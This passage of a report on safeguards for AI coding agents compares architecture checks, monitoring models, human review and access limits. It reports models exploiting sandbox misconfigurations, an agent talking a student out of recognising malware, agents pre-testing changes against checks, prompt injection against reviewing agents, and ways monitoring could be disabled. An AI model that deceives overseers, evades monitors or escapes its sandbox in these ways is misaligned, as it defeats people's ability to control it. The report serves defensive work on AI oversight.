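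| **What it cannot see** | Purpose, data sent over a permitted connection, and dependencies the tool misses | Activity outside its coverage and plans the agent doesn't write down | Changes that nobody reads and flaws that look like honest mistakes | Misuse of access that the agent needs for its work |
| **What it costs** | Little computing, plus time to maintain rules and investigate false alarms | Running a second model, plus time to investigate flags | Many hours of skilled work, and delay | Setup, maintenance, and tasks the agent can no longer do |
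| **Who could switch it off** | Anyone who controls the rules or the pipeline settings | Anyone who controls the monitor or the records it reads | Anyone who can waive or bypass the approval requirement | Administrators of the machines and network |

An architecture check relies on the agent being unable to interfere with it, whatever the agent's intentions. Monitoring depends more on what the agent knows. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring of Mythos Preview relies to a significant extent on "security by obscurity", and would be somewhat less effective if the model's training had included details of the monitoring.

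Access limits have to be set up correctly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports that models used various configuration mistakes in its sandboxes, although none of these compromised outside systems. The company moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation, and paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations after the July incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI reports that it could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

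Those pauses probably take up much more time than an import check would, even counting the time people spend on false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because isolation can stop a running agent from reaching a real network, which an import check can't do.

A person or program with the right permissions could switch off any of the four measures. Anthropic says its monitoring setup for Mythos Preview left some simple ways to disable it, though the company thought the model was unlikely to exploit them competently without being told about them. An agent that controls a repository's settings might be able to turn off both the architecture check and the requirement for human approval. Protecting the rule files is therefore not enough if the agent's account also controls those settings. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to its models' weights, the numbers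 that make up a trained model, and a team could likewise require a second person to approve changes to its safeguards.

### Fixed rules and judgment

The best argument for a fixed check is that persuasion cannot change its result. In the July incident, the student correctly recognized malware, but the agent's replies made him doubt his conclusion. Replies, reassuring descriptions and code comments do not affect an import check. Anyone who doubts the result can run the check again on the same version and get the same answer. It is also fast enough to run on every change, including the thousands that no person will read. Persuasion can still matter when code fails the check and someone argues for an exception, as one architect's team did in Buckley and colleagues' study.

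One objection to fixed checks is that they are narrow and an agent can study them in advance. An agent that can run the same tool privately can discard failing versions of its change before anyone else sees them. If the tool misses a particular kind of dependency every time, repeated attempts give defenders no extra chance to catch it, whereas a monitoring model may catch on the second attempt what it missed on the first.

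That objection is weaker against a rule without gaps. If the gate rejects every outside package not on an approved list, and the agent can't change the list, knowing the rule doesn't help the agent add an unapproved package. Knowing the rule in advance helps only where the rule omits something harmful or the tool fails to enforce it, and both are likely with an ordinary architecture checker.

Reviewers, whether people or models, can consider what a change is for. Suppose an agent says it is adding delivery instructions to the online shop's messages to its courier, but the new code also sends card numbers. The dependency rule allows this edit. A reviewer who compares the description with the code has a good chance of noticing that a courier doesn't need card numbers.

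Human reviewers make mistakes and take time. A deliberately miscalculated refund may look like an ordinary error even after someone finds it. Anthropic expects its own investigations to catch blatant misbehavior but says they may miss subtler cases without clear evidence. Model reviewers are faster than people, but they can also misjudge a change, and hostile text in the code can influence them. Their verdicts may vary from one run to the next, so a model's pass is harder to reproduce than an import check's.

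### How much code people can review

When agents write most of the code, the number of pull requests can grow faster than the number of human reviewers. In April 2026, the firm that He and colleagues followed had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many developers acting as reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
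| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent approval from human reviewers | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did at least as much reviewing in total as before. If these shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of requests with a written comment rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7), while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11 ≈ 9). The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

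The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers had more to read in each one. After the firm set its target, AI-authored requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. The number of review rounds did not rise, so the delay doesn't seem to come from extra rework. Late in the study, the firm began sending some requests through AI review and automatic approval, which removed the wait for a human reviewer.

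This evidence comes from one firm that was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending for the tools. He et al. also describe the review trends without estimating how much of the change AI caused. Comments are an imperfect measure of care, because a reviewer can read a change closely and approve it without commenting. Still, a team with similar growth would be unwise to assume that human review will catch what an architecture check misses.

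He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may merge without human review, and keeping track of which code people no longer examine. A module map can help with both. In the shop, the team could use it to mark the 40 service and network files as ones a person must always read, but would still need to protect other sensitive code, such as the files that handle passwords.

### The argument for ending routine human review

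In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) proposes a more radical response, in which coding agents replace human reviewers for most changes. The essay, published in June, draws on existing research and presents no new experiment. The purposes of code review include finding defects, enforcing conventions, spreading knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve all of these at lower cost.

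Part of the argument is that human review has always been worse than people assume. Studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly suggest small improvements, comment on style or ask questions, and are poor at finding deep logical errors. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and useful feedback often takes more than a day to arrive. An agent can read the whole file, its tests, its history and the documentation, then fix a problem and rerun the tests without waiting for anyone.

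Monperrus regards having agents write code and people review it as a dead end. The faster the agents work, the longer the review queue becomes, and tired reviewers approve code because it looks right and the tests pass, so the review provides much less assurance than it appears to. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review the code, with people stepping in when that agent is uncertain or when a change exceeds a defined level of risk. High-risk changes, new architectural decisions and regulated code would still need human approval.

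The growth in silent approvals at the firm He and colleagues studied fits this description. But reverts and follow-up fixes stayed flat there, so the study does not show that the remaining human reviews had become worthless. It also can't show that replacing them would be safe.

The essay admits five objections and answers most of them:

1. A model may miss a defect and approve the change without expressing any doubt. Monperrus suggests requiring several independent agents to agree and training reviewers to report uncertainty.
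2. If models from the same family write and review the code, they may have the same blind spots. The proposed remedy is to use specialized models for security approval.
3. Someone can hide instructions in code to manipulate the agent that reviews it. The essay says that no complete defense exists, and that organizations should treat this as a major threat.
4. Models may not understand a system's long-term design well enough to protect it. Monperrus replies that pull request reviews seldom do this anyway, and that design documents and separate architecture reviews are better suited to it.
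5. Someone has to take responsibility for harm to users, and models may not recognize ethical problems. The essay assigns these questions mainly to the people who set requirements and to monitoring after release.

An architecture check could partly fill the gap left by the fourth reply. A design document doesn't prevent a forbidden import, and a separate architecture review may happen months after the import enters the code. The check can apply the documented rules to every change, but people still have to decide whether the rules are good.

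The proposal depends most on the reviewing agent's honesty when that agent decides whether to involve a person. If the agent is also untrusted, or if hostile text has influenced it, it may approve a harmful change and report no uncertainty. A fixed rule could decide instead. For instance, a person could review every change to a module with network access, whatever the reviewing agent concluded. This would preserve much of the saving that Monperrus wants if most changes fall outside those modules.

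### Why similar safeguards add less protection

The second objection, about shared blind spots, applies to any combination of safeguards. If the first measure misses a share *m* of harmful changes, and the second misses a share *c* of those, then the share that gets past both is *mc*. If each measure misses 30% of harmful changes and their misses are unrelated, 9% get past both. If the second measure misses everything the first one misses, *c* is 1 and 30% get through, the same as with the first measure alone.

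Two measures that work separately can still miss the same changes, because some changes are harder for both to detect. In an invented example, half of all harmful changes are crude, and each measure misses 5% of them. The other half are subtle, and each measure misses 55%. Each measure therefore misses 30% overall. Even if their mistakes are unrelated within each group, together they miss 0.25% of the crude changes and about 30% of the subtle ones, or about 15% of the total. An agent that makes only subtle changes would get about 30% of them past both measures. Multiplying the two average miss rates gives only 9%, so this method can make a combination look much safer than it is.

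Dependency rules, comparisons of code capabilities and runtime limits on network addresses all allow the edit that sends card numbers to the courier, because they control which connections the code may use and don't examine the information it sends. A second architecture checker might find imports that the first one missed, but it would allow this edit too. Checking the flow of data or having someone read the change is a better addition here, even if it has a higher miss rate on its own than the second checker.

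Using several AI reviewers may also add less than expected, because their criticisms tend to overlap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of scientific papers with the help of 45 expert scientists. The overlap in specific criticisms was 20.9% between AI reviewers, 5.1% between a human and an AI reviewer, and 3.4% between human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers picked out 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticized, but made only about 46% of the human panel's specific criticisms.

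This result is a reason to doubt that several similar models amount to several independent reviewers, although it comes from reviews of scientific papers rather than code, and concerns shared criticisms rather than shared misses. It also supports using both human and AI reviewers, because 82% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct. A coding team could learn more by planting defects in code and giving the same code to human and AI reviewers.

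Even measures that start out independent may come to share blind spots because of how people use them. He et al. cite warnings from automation research that people rely too much on automation when they can't keep up with what they supervise. A busy reviewer who sees that the architecture check has passed may read the change less carefully. That is reasonable when looking for forbidden imports, but a mistake when the concern is what a permitted module does with customer data. The message on a passed check could state what it covers, for example that it found no forbidden imports and did not examine data flows.

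More safeguards also produce more alarms, and often the same few people have to investigate them. A measure that catches little that the others miss could reduce overall protection by taking reviewers away from changes that need judgment. To find out whether it does, a team has to run the same harmful and harmless changes through all its measures, then record how many harmful changes get past every one and how much time people spend on false alarms. The team can't calculate how many harmful changes get past every measure from the measures' separate detection rates.
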